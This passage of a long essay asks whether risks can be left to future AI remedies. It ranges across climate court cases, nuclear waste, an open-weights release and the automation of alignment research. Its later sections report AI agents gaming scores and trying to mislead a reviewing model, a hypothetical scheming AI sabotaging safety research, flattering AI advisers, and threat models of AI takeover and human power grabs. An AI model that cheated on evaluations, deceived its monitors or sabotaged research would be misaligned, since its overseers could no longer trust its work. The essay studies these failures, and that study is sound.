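People who expect to leave a danger behind may also offer to leave the means of dealing with it. In a 2010 essay, Gardiner discusses an argument for *arming the future* in this way. The argument is that governments ought to cut emissions but probably won't cut them enough. Later people might therefore face a climate emergency in which their least bad option was to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. On this view, they could do so safely only if scientists had already studied the method, so scientists should start studying it now.

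Gardiner objects that this treats the emergency as something that simply happened to us, when present people are helping to cause it and could still do more to prevent it. If they don't, he argues, they owe later people more than a research programme.

The means may also be terrible to use. Spraying particles could disrupt rainfall and harm people in other countries, or commit the next generation to continuing it. Gardiner argues, in a passage Bourban quotes, that we would then be forcing one generation to harm another "and so mar itself". To *mar* someone in this sense is to leave a lasting stain on their life by making them do something dreadful, even if it was their best option. A doctor who must choose which of two patients gets the only ventilator may be troubled by that decision for years. If someone carelessly broke a second ventilator, that person has wronged the doctor as well as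 the patient who dies.

Similarly, if a dangerous model spread widely, a later government might have no way to stop the misuse except to search everyone's private messages or give a defensive AI system the power to shut down other people's computers. The developer would have wronged the officials who had to make that choice, as well as the people whose messages they read.

It can still be right to help future people defend themselves. A charity that had no part in creating the danger might do a great deal of good by paying for defensive research. The developer might too, but its funding, like the chemist's promise of an antidote, would not justify creating the danger.

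### Nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. A government can bury it deep in stable rock and seal the tunnels so that nobody has to look after it, or keep it where later people can reach it. They could then repair a leaking container, reuse the fuel or apply a better method of disposal, but they would also have to guard it and pay for its upkeep. A 1997 international treaty requires countries to aim to avoid "undue burdens on future generations", which is a reason to seal the fuel away, but respect for later people's choices is a reason to keep it accessible. France has tried to combine the two through a 2006 law that requires its planned deep repository to remain reversible for at least a hundred years.

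Sealed disposal protects people even if nobody invents a better method and later governments are too poor or disorganised to act. Reversible storage is easier to justify the closer it comes to providing the same protection. Publishing a model's weights combines the drawbacks of both options, because nobody can retrieve the copies and somebody has to keep defending against them. A developer that keeps the weights private for another year can still publish them afterwards.

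### What courts and treaty bodies have decided

Courts usually decide whether a government has broken a particular legal duty rather than what the best policy would be, so they may find no breach where a philosopher would see a wrong.

In 2015, New Zealand sent Ioane Teitiota back to his home country of Kiribati, a group of low islands in the Pacific. He took his case to the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. He argued that New Zealand had put his life at risk because Kiribati would become uninhabitable within ten to fifteen years.

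In *Teitiota v New Zealand* (2019), the Committee accepted that rising seas would probably make Kiribati uninhabitable. But it thought ten to fifteen years could give Kiribati time, with other countries' help, to protect its people or move them elsewhere. It found no violation of the right to life.

This was a fairly limited endorsement of Kiribati's plans, because the Committee asked only whether New Zealand's assessment of the risk was clearly arbitrary or mistaken. It also warned that life in Kiribati might become incompatible with human dignity well before the sea covered the islands. Two members dissented. One, Vasilka Sancin, observed that Kiribati had adopted water and sanitation policies but had yet to carry out their early priorities. She thought New Zealand should have had to show that the family would have safe drinking water.

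The UN Human Rights Committee returned to the question in *Billy v Australia* (2022), a complaint by residents of low islands in the Torres Strait, off northern Australia. They too expected their islands to become uninhabitable within ten to fifteen years. Australia had finished several coastal works on one island and expected to complete sea walls on the others by 2023. The Committee again thought there could be enough time to protect the islanders or relocate them, and did not find a violation of the right to life.

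It did find that Australia had violated their rights to family life, home and culture. Floods had already reached villages and burial grounds, and salt water had ruined gardens. Community members had been raising the problem since the 1990s, and Australia had not explained why it took so long to build the walls.

Carlos Gómez Martínez, who dissented, found these conclusions inconsistent. He did not see how the Committee could find Australia's measures too weak to protect the islanders' homes and culture when it could not say they were too weak to protect their lives. One answer is that the Committee thought the threat to life lay mainly in the future, when the walls would be standing, but the walls had come too late to protect gardens and graves that the sea had already damaged. Three other members would also have found a violation of the right to life. They argued that promises of future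 projects that had "not yet occurred" were not sufficient remedies for damage already done.

The staff in the release case could draw some support from these decisions, since the Committee took expected protection into account. But people already know how to build sea walls and move families, and Australia had begun the work. The staff expect a defence that nobody has built, and some of the misuse would happen before it exists. The decisions on Australia's delay also suggest that a later remedy does not excuse harm that people suffer while waiting for it.

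The German case *Neubauer* concerned the burden of the remedy itself. A 2019 law required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030 but set no limits for later years, and young people were among those who challenged it. In *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did not find that the state had failed in its duty to protect life. It reasoned that legislators have some freedom to choose how to protect people, and that measures to adapt to a warmer climate could provide additional protection.

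The court nevertheless found that the law violated the complainants' freedoms. If Germany used up most of its carbon budget by 2030, it would have to make the remaining cuts very quickly. Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, so the state might then have to restrict almost every kind of freedom. The court held that one generation may not use up much of the budget while making relatively small cuts if that leaves drastic cuts to the next.

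But the court let Germany leave work for later. The target for 2030 stayed in force, and parliament had until the end of 2022 to explain how the cuts would continue afterwards. The court wrote in its *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) that the law had to create a framework that would make further developments possible. A government that expects new technology to solve a problem must therefore help bring that technology about and start early enough for people to adjust.

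The court also gave little weight to carbon removal because it thought most of the carbon dioxide was unlikely to be removable in the foreseeable future. It added that Germany could not escape its responsibility by pointing to other countries' emissions. An AI developer might point to its competitors in a similar way.

The staff compare the price of the safeguard with the price of the later defence, but they leave out a burden identified in *Neubauer*. A later defence may restrict people's freedom as well as cost money. If a government has to license powerful computers or limit who can buy laboratory equipment because of an old model, many people who never misused anything will be less free.

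In July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, held in an advisory opinion that countries must act with *due diligence* to prevent significant harm to the climate. This roughly means doing what can reasonably be expected with the means they have. The standard is stringent, and what it requires depends partly on each country's capabilities. Gentian Zyberi, a member of the Human Rights Committee, had similarly argued in *Billy* that countries with greater capacity to act, or very high emissions, must meet a higher standard.

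The principle concerns the means a country has when it acts, so it does not imply that people can wait until they are more capable. Better defensive AI would increase what governments owe once they have it, without reducing what they owe before then.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law requires countries to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the *precautionary principle*, under which people should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when delay may have irreversible consequences. They consider this a general principle of international law, and argue that together with the right to life it requires countries to act before anyone can say how likely extinction is.

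Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about the exact content of the precautionary principle. After *Teitiota* and *Billy*, a government could also reply that it still has time to intervene. That reply seems much weaker for human extinction than for rising seas, because there is nowhere to relocate everyone and no one would survive to be compensated. But the argument is about extinction and the duties of countries, so it would apply to the release case mainly by requiring a government to regulate the developer, and only if the model added to the risk of a catastrophe on that scale.

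### What carries over to AI

Deferral is somewhat easier to defend for AI than for carbon emissions. The expected defences against AI would come from AI itself, so a society that stopped developing it would lose them along with the dangers, whereas burning coal does not help anyone invent better carbon removal. But the developer in the release case could continue its research without publishing an unprotected model.

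The remedy is also less dependable because it comes from the same source as the harm. Carbon dioxide will behave in 2050 as it does now, so engineers know what they will have to remove. But malicious users will also have better AI in six years, and may use it to improve the old model or find weaknesses in the new defences. The defensive AI would also have to be aligned, a problem that carbon removal does not have.

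The staff forecast that people will wait years rather than generations for the remedy. Many of those at risk can therefore vote, complain or sue while the people who made the decision are still around to answer for it, which makes Gardiner's buck-passing harder. But a company can transfer a risk to people alive today just as it can to their grandchildren. The complainants in *Teitiota*, *Billy* and *Neubauer* were worried about the next ten or twenty years, so their cases resemble the release case more closely than arguments about distant generations do.

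The German court doubted whether a plan published in 2025 would leave enough time to organise the cuts needed from 2031. Software spreads faster than power stations, so Shue's doubt about scale may apply less to a defence that a company can copy in seconds, though hospitals and water companies would still have to install it.

Irreversibility is a greater problem for the developer than for a government cutting emissions too slowly. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to the danger, so the government can speed up its cuts next year and still keep the overshoot fairly small. The developer cannot undo a release, so if it wants to follow Lenzi's advice and defer only a little, it has to do so beforehand, for example by letting customers use the model on the company's computers while its engineers finish the safeguard.

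## Whether the remedy can arrive in time and be used

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the chance to fit a safeguard that same day, although its staff do not expect a remedy for another six years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes several ways in which help from later AI can come too late or do no good. MacAskill and Moorhouse were thinking of problems that people might leave to an aligned superintelligence, but their conditions suit less powerful remedies too. Put as questions, they are:

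- Could the harm happen before AI can deal with it?
- Could the best chance of preventing the harm pass before then?
- Could the remedy exist but reach people late, give them biased help, go unused or be open to only a few?

A yes to any of these three questions is a reason to act now, though a precaution may still not be worth taking. If all three answers are no, early work will probably make little difference.

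### Harms that come before the remedy

One example is a power grab by a small group, which would then control any better AI that came later. MacAskill expects this danger to arise before AI could take over by itself. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he explained that the ability to take over is roughly intelligence, in a broad sense that includes strategy, multiplied by the power one already has. If a takeover requires a product of 100, a president with a power of 20 would need an AI with an intelligence of only 5, while an AI that started with a power of 1 would need an intelligence of 100. People would also be watching the AI, and would resist once they noticed what it was doing.

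The gap between the two dangers might be short. An AI that can plan a coup can probably also do a good deal of AI research, so systems that are far more capable might follow within months. But a coup may take only a few days.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested another case, in which AI that specialises in biology helps people make weapons before any AI can work out how governments should respond. MacAskill agreed that this could happen. A forecast that AI will soon be very capable is therefore not enough, because protective abilities have to arrive before harmful ones do damage. The staff in the release case already concede that some misuse will come first.

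### Chances that close early

Some harms lie far in the future, but people can prevent them only now. For example, governments are settling norms and laws on autonomous weapons that could affect how large their drone armies later become. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. The last significant one has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

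Institutions are slow, and better AI will not necessarily speed them up much. American regulators held a key meeting on emergency authorisation for Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that they had to give at least 15 days' public notice, which more capable scientists could not have shortened. Leaders also hold office for years, so whoever is in charge when superintelligence arrives may have taken the job well before.

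The chance to prevent lasting harm can also pass before anyone has the means to make an outcome last. In *Better Futures*, a collection of essays from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (August 2025) imagines leaders who can secure their position for only ten years. If they use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty, they may never lose power. Their opponents would have to stop them at the beginning, when their hold on power still looks temporary.

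### A sure share or a chance of everything

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows which side will win. Suppose the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, and the winner will control everything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that they could agree in advance to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it.

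The two amount to the same share on average, since 20 per cent of 100 is 20. But extra resources usually matter less the more one already has. The first fifth of a country's resources might secure its safety, health and independence, while the last fifth might go on things it would hardly miss.

A simple way to represent this is to value a share at its square root, so that everything is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. A sure 20 per cent is then worth about 0.45. A 20 per cent chance of everything is worth only 0.20, so the weaker country would need a 45 per cent chance of winning before it preferred to race. The stronger country gains as well, because a sure 80 per cent is worth about 0.89 to it, compared with 0.80 for an 80 per cent chance of everything. In the later essays, MacAskill likewise argues that the United States should much prefer 80 per cent of a very large pie to an 80 per cent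 chance of the whole pie.

Once the stronger country has won, it has no self-interested reason to share, because keeping everything is worth 1 to it and sharing is worth 0.89. Its interest in a deal fades even before it wins. It gains about 0.09 from a deal when its chance of winning is 80 per cent, but if that chance rises to 99 per cent, it gains only about 0.005 by settling for a sure 99 per cent. If countries wait until the likely winner is clearer, the stronger one may therefore no longer have a reason to agree.

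The example depends on what leaders want. Someone who valued every extra dollar equally would not care whether they got a sure million or a 50% chance of two million. Wiblin remarked to MacAskill in another interview in February 2026 that all sane people are more cautious than this about resources. Power may be different, because a ruler who mainly wants to have no rivals might value the last fifth most.

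The share also has to be safe. A country with a fifth of the world's power might lose it to a neighbour with four fifths, and would have given up its chance of winning for nothing. The later essays suggest that countries could one day build their military AI to obey a treaty and let each other verify this, but that would take advances in reading what an AI has learned. Countries that want such a guarantee in time for an agreement therefore have to start work on it early.

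The same reasoning applies within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to seize the government. As it becomes clearer who could do so, those people will have more reason and more power to block rules that would stop them.

### Getting the remedy to the people who need it

A technically possible remedy may still arrive late because nobody has asked for it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill and Wiblin agreed that an AI company would almost certainly put its first very capable models to work on improving AI, not on questions such as how to govern space. People can get help with those questions sooner by collecting the data an AI would need and stating the questions clearly. When AI is improving very fast, getting a remedy even a few months sooner might mean that it arrives before the harm.

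The help may also be biased. An AI adviser might tell a politician how to stay in office, or agree with whatever the politician thinks. Wiblin gave a more worrying case when he spoke to MacAskill again for 80,000 Hours in 2026. If the head of an AI company asked an AI whether to launch a product early to keep up with competitors, despite fears that the product was catastrophically misaligned, a flattering adviser would say yes. MacAskill added that it matters a great deal how an AI behaves when told to align the next generation of AI.

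Officials may not use good AI advice because they are not allowed to consult an AI, do not trust it or dislike the advice. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models in early 2025. Officials can already get advice from impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty or personal acquaintance. There is little reason to expect them to treat AI advice very differently unless somebody prepares them for it.

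Finally, only a few people may have access to the remedy. The developer's proposal looks best on this point, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a model whose weights are public. A clinic that could not afford a commercial defence might build one from the published model. But while MacAskill and Moorhouse favour wide access to AI advice, they also want to keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to design bioweapons, from spreading with it. The safeguard would help the developer offer wide access to advice without spreading that knowledge.

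### Work that can wait

Some work is better left for later. Suppose chemists would need ten years to search by hand through a set of possible drugs, and in three years an AI will be able to do it in a week. Anything the chemists find after that will add almost nothing. Any drug they find sooner could still save patients who would otherwise die during those three years, so there is a case for continuing part of the search. But it would be a mistake to plan the whole ten years without accounting for the AI.

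Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, is a different case because it could be dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to come late in a period of rapid progress, when people will already have very capable AI to help them deal with it, so they see limited value in preparing now. They would still like a few people to become experts, since the technology could affect other problems.

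These examples are persuasive partly because waiting has so few downsides. People can still search for drugs later, and those who stop searching have not made anyone ill. They are like a passer-by who leaves a rescue to a better swimmer. A company that was itself about to release a dangerous nanotechnology could hardly make the same argument.

### The circularity objection

Alignment is the one task that even the sceptic in MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper would not leave for later, because every other remedy depends on it. The objection to leaving it can be set out in three steps:

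1. Later AI will provide the remedy only if it is aligned.
2. It will be aligned only if somebody does enough alignment work first.
3. So people cannot skip that work because they expect the remedy.

A company that reasoned otherwise would be relying on a remedy it could use only after solving the problem the remedy was meant to solve.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) supports the first step, though it argues that humans should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions, since AI could be wiser, more virtuous and quicker than they are. Bentham's Bulldog would first want strong evidence that the AI has no hidden motives, and a record of making smaller decisions well, such as those involved in running a company. If someone this enthusiastic about AI treats alignment as a precondition, people who only want AI to clean up after an earlier model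 should too.

The objection does not apply to a charity that stops funding manual drug searches, as long as other people are doing the alignment work. It does not directly apply to the release either, because the safeguard concerns misuse. But the staff are relying on a defensive AI that somebody will have to align, and they have not said who will do that or offered to pay for it.

### Whether each generation can help align the next

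People who want AI to do alignment research can reply, as Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved*, that they need only an AI they can trust with this research, not a superintelligence. That AI can help align the next one, which can help align the one after that. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that this approach, which he called the "superalignment plan", should be the baseline plan. In his version, the early AI need not be fully aligned, as long as supervision and incentives are enough to get useful work out of it.

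The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives a fuller argument by comparing two routes to an aligned superintelligence. Humans could do all the research themselves, or they could first build an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

1. Building this AI researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence.
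2. So if humans could build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the AI researcher.
3. With its help, they could still do anything they could have done alone.

It is therefore possible to reach a remedy through the AI researcher whenever humans could reach one alone. It may also be possible when humans alone could not, and it would probably be faster.

This is a good argument for preferring one route, but it does not show that either will work. Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of success, but names three things that could go wrong: people may be unable to judge the research, they may not give the work enough time and money, or the AI may be scheming against them.

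How well people can judge research depends on the subject. If the goal is to raise a score, they can look at the score, and in ordinary science they can repeat an experiment or check a proof. But some questions about alignment are more like philosophy, where people can only think hard about whether an answer is right and have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. AI can help reviewers, though perhaps not enough. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that it would enable online crowdworkers to evaluate new work in string theory. He proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to find better ways of checking the rest.

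Critics doubt that the checking will keep up. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that humans judge in systematically flawed ways. An AI that learns from human judgements may learn these flaws. It may also produce so much research that nobody notices when many results share the same mistake. Ten studies that rely on the same faulty test look like ten pieces of evidence, but the fault invalidates all of them.

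Nobody can check for a fault they have not thought of. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which reports experiments with AI systems acting as researchers, names unknown and rare failures as one way the approach could break down.

AI may also be better at making AI more capable than at making it safe. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that companies can ultimately measure capability by fairly objective results, such as revenue, and can try again when an attempt fails. They have to rely on fallible human judgement to measure alignment, and may not get a second attempt. If this is right, automating research may speed up the danger more than the remedy.

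A scheming AI would make all of this harder. It could sabotage its research, or hold back its best ideas while appearing to try hard. Carlsmith considers whether people could still get good research from such an AI, and finds the prospect "quite scary".

Defenders of the plan can answer that each step is small. A research team may well be able to check a system slightly more capable than itself, even if it could not check a superintelligence, and each trustworthy generation can then help to check the next. But small errors can add up. If each of ten handovers had an independent 95 per cent chance of preserving what matters, the chance that all ten did would be only about 60 per cent. The odds would be better if later generations noticed and repaired earlier faults, and worse if they inherited and hid them.

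The step-by-step reply answers the charge of circularity, because people need not rely on any AI before they have grounds to trust it. But it gives a company no reason to do less about alignment now. Humans have to make the first generation trustworthy, and everything later depends on how well they do it. They also need time to check each step, which is why Carlsmith still considers it extremely important to hold back AI capabilities. A company may reasonably leave to later AI the research that only more capable systems need.

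### Postponing the danger instead of the precaution

MacAskill's later essays put more weight on delaying the events that would make a problem urgent, so that better AI has a chance to arrive first. People can sometimes do this instead of preparing for the problem now. Forethought lists several ways to delay such events, including slowing a period of very rapid AI progress and restricting the settlement of space.

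People can also make commitments that expire. MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every law and constitution naturally lapses after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary. MacAskill recommends the same approach for questions people do not yet know how to answer, such as what rights to give AI systems. He warns that rival groups may spend a great deal fighting for influence whenever an agreement comes up for renewal.

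In the 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill applied similar reasoning to the future as a whole. He thinks people know too little about the best possible society to aim directly for it, and that locking in today's best guesses would also lock in errors they cannot yet see. He argues that they should instead try to reach a state from which society can steer itself towards something good. On this view, people may leave even very important moral questions to their successors, as long as those successors will still be free to answer them.

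The staff in the release case are wrong to want the irreversible release now and the safeguard later. MacAskill's advice would be to add the safeguard now or delay the release.

### Four harms compared

Space settlement belongs in the comparison with the other harms, even though it may seem remote. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. MacAskill also thinks, without much confidence, that star systems would be easier to defend than to attack, because an attacker would have to cross several light years and the defender could surround the system with dust that would destroy anything arriving at such speeds. Whoever reached them first might therefore keep almost everything indefinitely. The harm would be a grossly unfair or wasteful division of nearly all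 the resources anyone will ever use.

| Harm | Could it come before the remedy? | Could the chance to prevent it pass early? | Could the remedy fail to help? | What may wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Yes, and the AI that people hoped would help might be the one that takes over | Yes, once people can no longer check what AI does | Yes, a misaligned AI might sabotage its safety research | Research that only a more capable AI needs, once people can trust an earlier one to do it |
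| Human power grab | Yes, because people who already hold power can succeed with less capable AI | Yes, once it is clear who would gain | Yes, those who seized power would control the best AI | The details of institutions that nobody needs yet |
| Release of weights that nobody can recall | Yes, misuse can begin soon after the release | Yes, on the day of the release | Yes, some likely victims may be unable to afford or install it | Some later defences, if the developer has fitted the safeguard |
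| Settlement of space | Probably not, because it is likely to need very advanced AI | Yes, if early rules or the first arrivals decide who owns what | Yes, whoever is ahead may prefer to seize what they can | How to divide the resources, if countries agree not to settle them yet |

Of the four, space is the best candidate for deferral. People can leave the division of distant stars to wiser successors, but only if nobody claims the stars in the meantime, and that requires an agreement before anyone is able to go. Forethought warns that settlement may begin only a few years after governments start to take it seriously.

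An agreement of that kind needs the cooperation of every country that could launch a probe, but the developer can postpone its own release without anyone's permission. The delay would protect people less if a competitor published a similar model in the meantime. Until that happens, the developer can still add the safeguard as long as it keeps its weights private.

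## What AI has so far shown it can do for safety

The staff in the release case expect AI to solve, within six years, a problem that nobody can solve today. They have some grounds for this, because AI has already made progress on mathematical problems where people had been stuck for decades. An early example is multiplying two four-by-four matrices, or grids of numbers. A method that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49 multiplications. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which include the square roots of negative numbers.

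Such results are evidence against the view that future AI will only do faster what people can already do. They are less informative about safety, because mathematicians can state such a problem exactly and check a proposed answer line by line. Nobody has stated the problem of aligning a superintelligence that exactly, and the staff have not said exactly what their remedy would have to do.

### How fast AI is improving

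METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They reviewed internal data on the performance of its models, its computing power and its workforce, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

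According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

The estimate is fairly fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

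Progress could speed up further, since better AI helps build better AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and read only its public version.

If AI improves twice as fast as the staff assumed, their six years might shrink to three. But METR measured progress in capability, not in making AI safe, and malicious users would also get more capable AI sooner. Forecasts may also become harder to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in public models.

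### AI agents as alignment researchers

More direct evidence comes from an experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner published in August 2026. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and helping with a harmful request that the user has disguised.

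For each kind, they gave five AI agents a small open model with roughly two to seven billion weights. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours to make the model behave better. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model and trained it for about half an hour on one processor. It then received a score and tried again.

The score was based on how much of the available improvement a method achieved:

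share of the gap closed = (new result − old result) ÷ (perfect result − old result)

If retraining raised a model's share of honest answers from 60 to 90 per cent, it closed three quarters of the gap to 100 per cent. Each agent had to improve results on three to five tests at once, and its overall score was the geometric mean of the shares it closed. With two tests, that is the square root of the two shares multiplied together, so closing 80 per cent of one gap and 20 per cent of the other scores 40 per cent, rather than the 50 an ordinary average would give. An agent that made no progress on one test scored zero overall.

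The agents never saw the test questions, and another AI model checked their code for forbidden shortcuts. Chen and colleagues also held out one test for each kind of misbehaviour, and in all ten cases the top method improved the result on that test too. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the ones the agents had trained.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent.

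This contest favoured the agents. They could keep revising their ideas after seeing how they performed, but the human researchers could not. The agents' winning score was also the best of roughly 150, so it was probably partly due to luck. For these reasons Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a human researcher $150, so few laboratories could afford to have people try 150 methods. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents.

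Some of the improvement may have come with losses in other abilities. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could only detect large losses. In all ten cases the winning method left the model somewhat worse at following detailed instructions. Each drop was small enough to be due to chance, but chance probably does not explain a drop in all ten cases.

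In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It could write training examples but not invent new training methods. The best version it produced scored 65 per cent on an automated audit covering all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

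This is the best evidence so far for the plan to have each generation of AI help align the next. It shows that a weaker model can do much of the known alignment work on a slightly stronger one. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only faults that people had thought to look for.

### What the agents did wrong

Chen and colleagues found that 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, involved cheating. In most of these cases, an agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the AI model that reviewed its proposals. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

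Three case studies from Arcadia Impact are less encouraging. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes agents that sometimes cheated blatantly when told to raise a score, and it was hard to predict when they would. Each run also produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes, and researchers who read them often misunderstood what had happened. In some cases the agents raised the score without achieving the purpose of the task.

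The value of a score depends on the quality of the test. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve their score on a single test instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to other situations. People who want this kind of help from AI first have to build several good tests.

Time may also be a problem. The agents could try so many methods because each attempt took half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only after an AI has been working for days. An agent studying those failures might manage a few attempts in a month, while other agents went on making AI more capable at the usual speed.

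### Judging which research is worth doing

A research director must choose which questions to pursue before anyone can measure the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI could make this choice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 safety research proposals, and ten human researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each proposal. Those four discussed the proposal in pairs and then revised their scores.

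Even the humans found this hard. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues counted only confident judgements made after discussion. For the final test, they kept 92 pairs in which a researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree with those choices 77 per cent of the time.

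The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the human choices 60 per cent of the time. With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between about 40 and 60 per cent in 19 out of 20 tests. Fable 5 therefore did only just well enough to suggest some skill, and the other models' results could all have come from guessing.

Just swapping the order of two proposals could also shift a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 percentage points. When two proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to.

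Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 per cent with more reasoning effort, and reached 69 per cent on pairs that answered different questions. However, a newer model is not necessarily a better judge. Opus 5, which Anthropic released after Fable 5, scored near chance.

A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both sides, since the humans spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 could not search the web. A deeper problem is that the test measures whether a model shares the researchers' preferences, which may be wrong. A model with better judgement than the humans might therefore do badly. But finding out which of two proposals was better would mean carrying out both and perhaps waiting years for the results. Nobody could yet tell such a model apart from one with poor judgement, so this possibility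 is hardly a reason to rely on a model that scores badly.

### Why checkable tasks and judgement come apart

Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which both scored near chance on TASTE, are among the best models on general tests of AI agents. They also observe that most efforts to automate research have focused on fields with clear measures of success, such as mathematics and software engineering.

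Part of the explanation is that models can get more practice on problems whose answers a computer can mark. A developer can have a model attempt millions of these problems and reinforce whatever worked. Judgements about research are harder to mark, because the developer would have to pay experts, who often disagree, or wait for the research to succeed or fail.

Checking answers also helps after training, because a model can make many attempts and keep the best. If an AI has a 2 per cent chance of finding a good method on each attempt, and a perfect test identifies any success, then 150 attempts give it about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

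Suppose instead that a reviewer has to judge the methods, and approves every good one but also one in ten of the bad ones. Out of 150 attempts, about three will be good, and the reviewer will approve those three along with about 15 of the 147 bad ones. Only about one approved method in six will work. The AI produces good methods as often as before, but its work is much less useful, and making more attempts will not improve the proportion.

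Asking several AI reviewers to catch the bad methods works well if they make different mistakes, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that AI agents tend to share the same weights, training and data. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98 per cent of the methods that the agents proposed to stop a model giving in to users' mistaken beliefs used the same basic technique. With a good test this did little harm, but if the technique had a flaw that the test missed, almost every method would have shared it.

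The line between the two kinds of task can move. Judging whether a bridge will stand was once a craft, and engineers can now calculate much of the answer. Some alignment questions may also become mathematical problems once somebody states them precisely, and AI's results in mathematics suggest that it could then help answer them. But stating a question precisely, and knowing whether it is still the question one cares about, takes the kind of judgement that TASTE is meant to measure.

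### Whether the answers will come in time

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks people will not settle the most important questions about AI before they have to act on them. In the TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent, a rough figure that reflects how many basic disagreements about AI remain open. Irving expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, so the essay calls for a pause in AI development now.

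Irving allows that AI may get better at judgement. According to Tom Reed, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Irving thinks that people overstate the gap between checkable and "fuzzy" tasks, and that superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, though it might take 10 to 20. Irving also sees some hope for alignment. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a debate in which he strongly disagreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that current institutions could not align a superintelligence.

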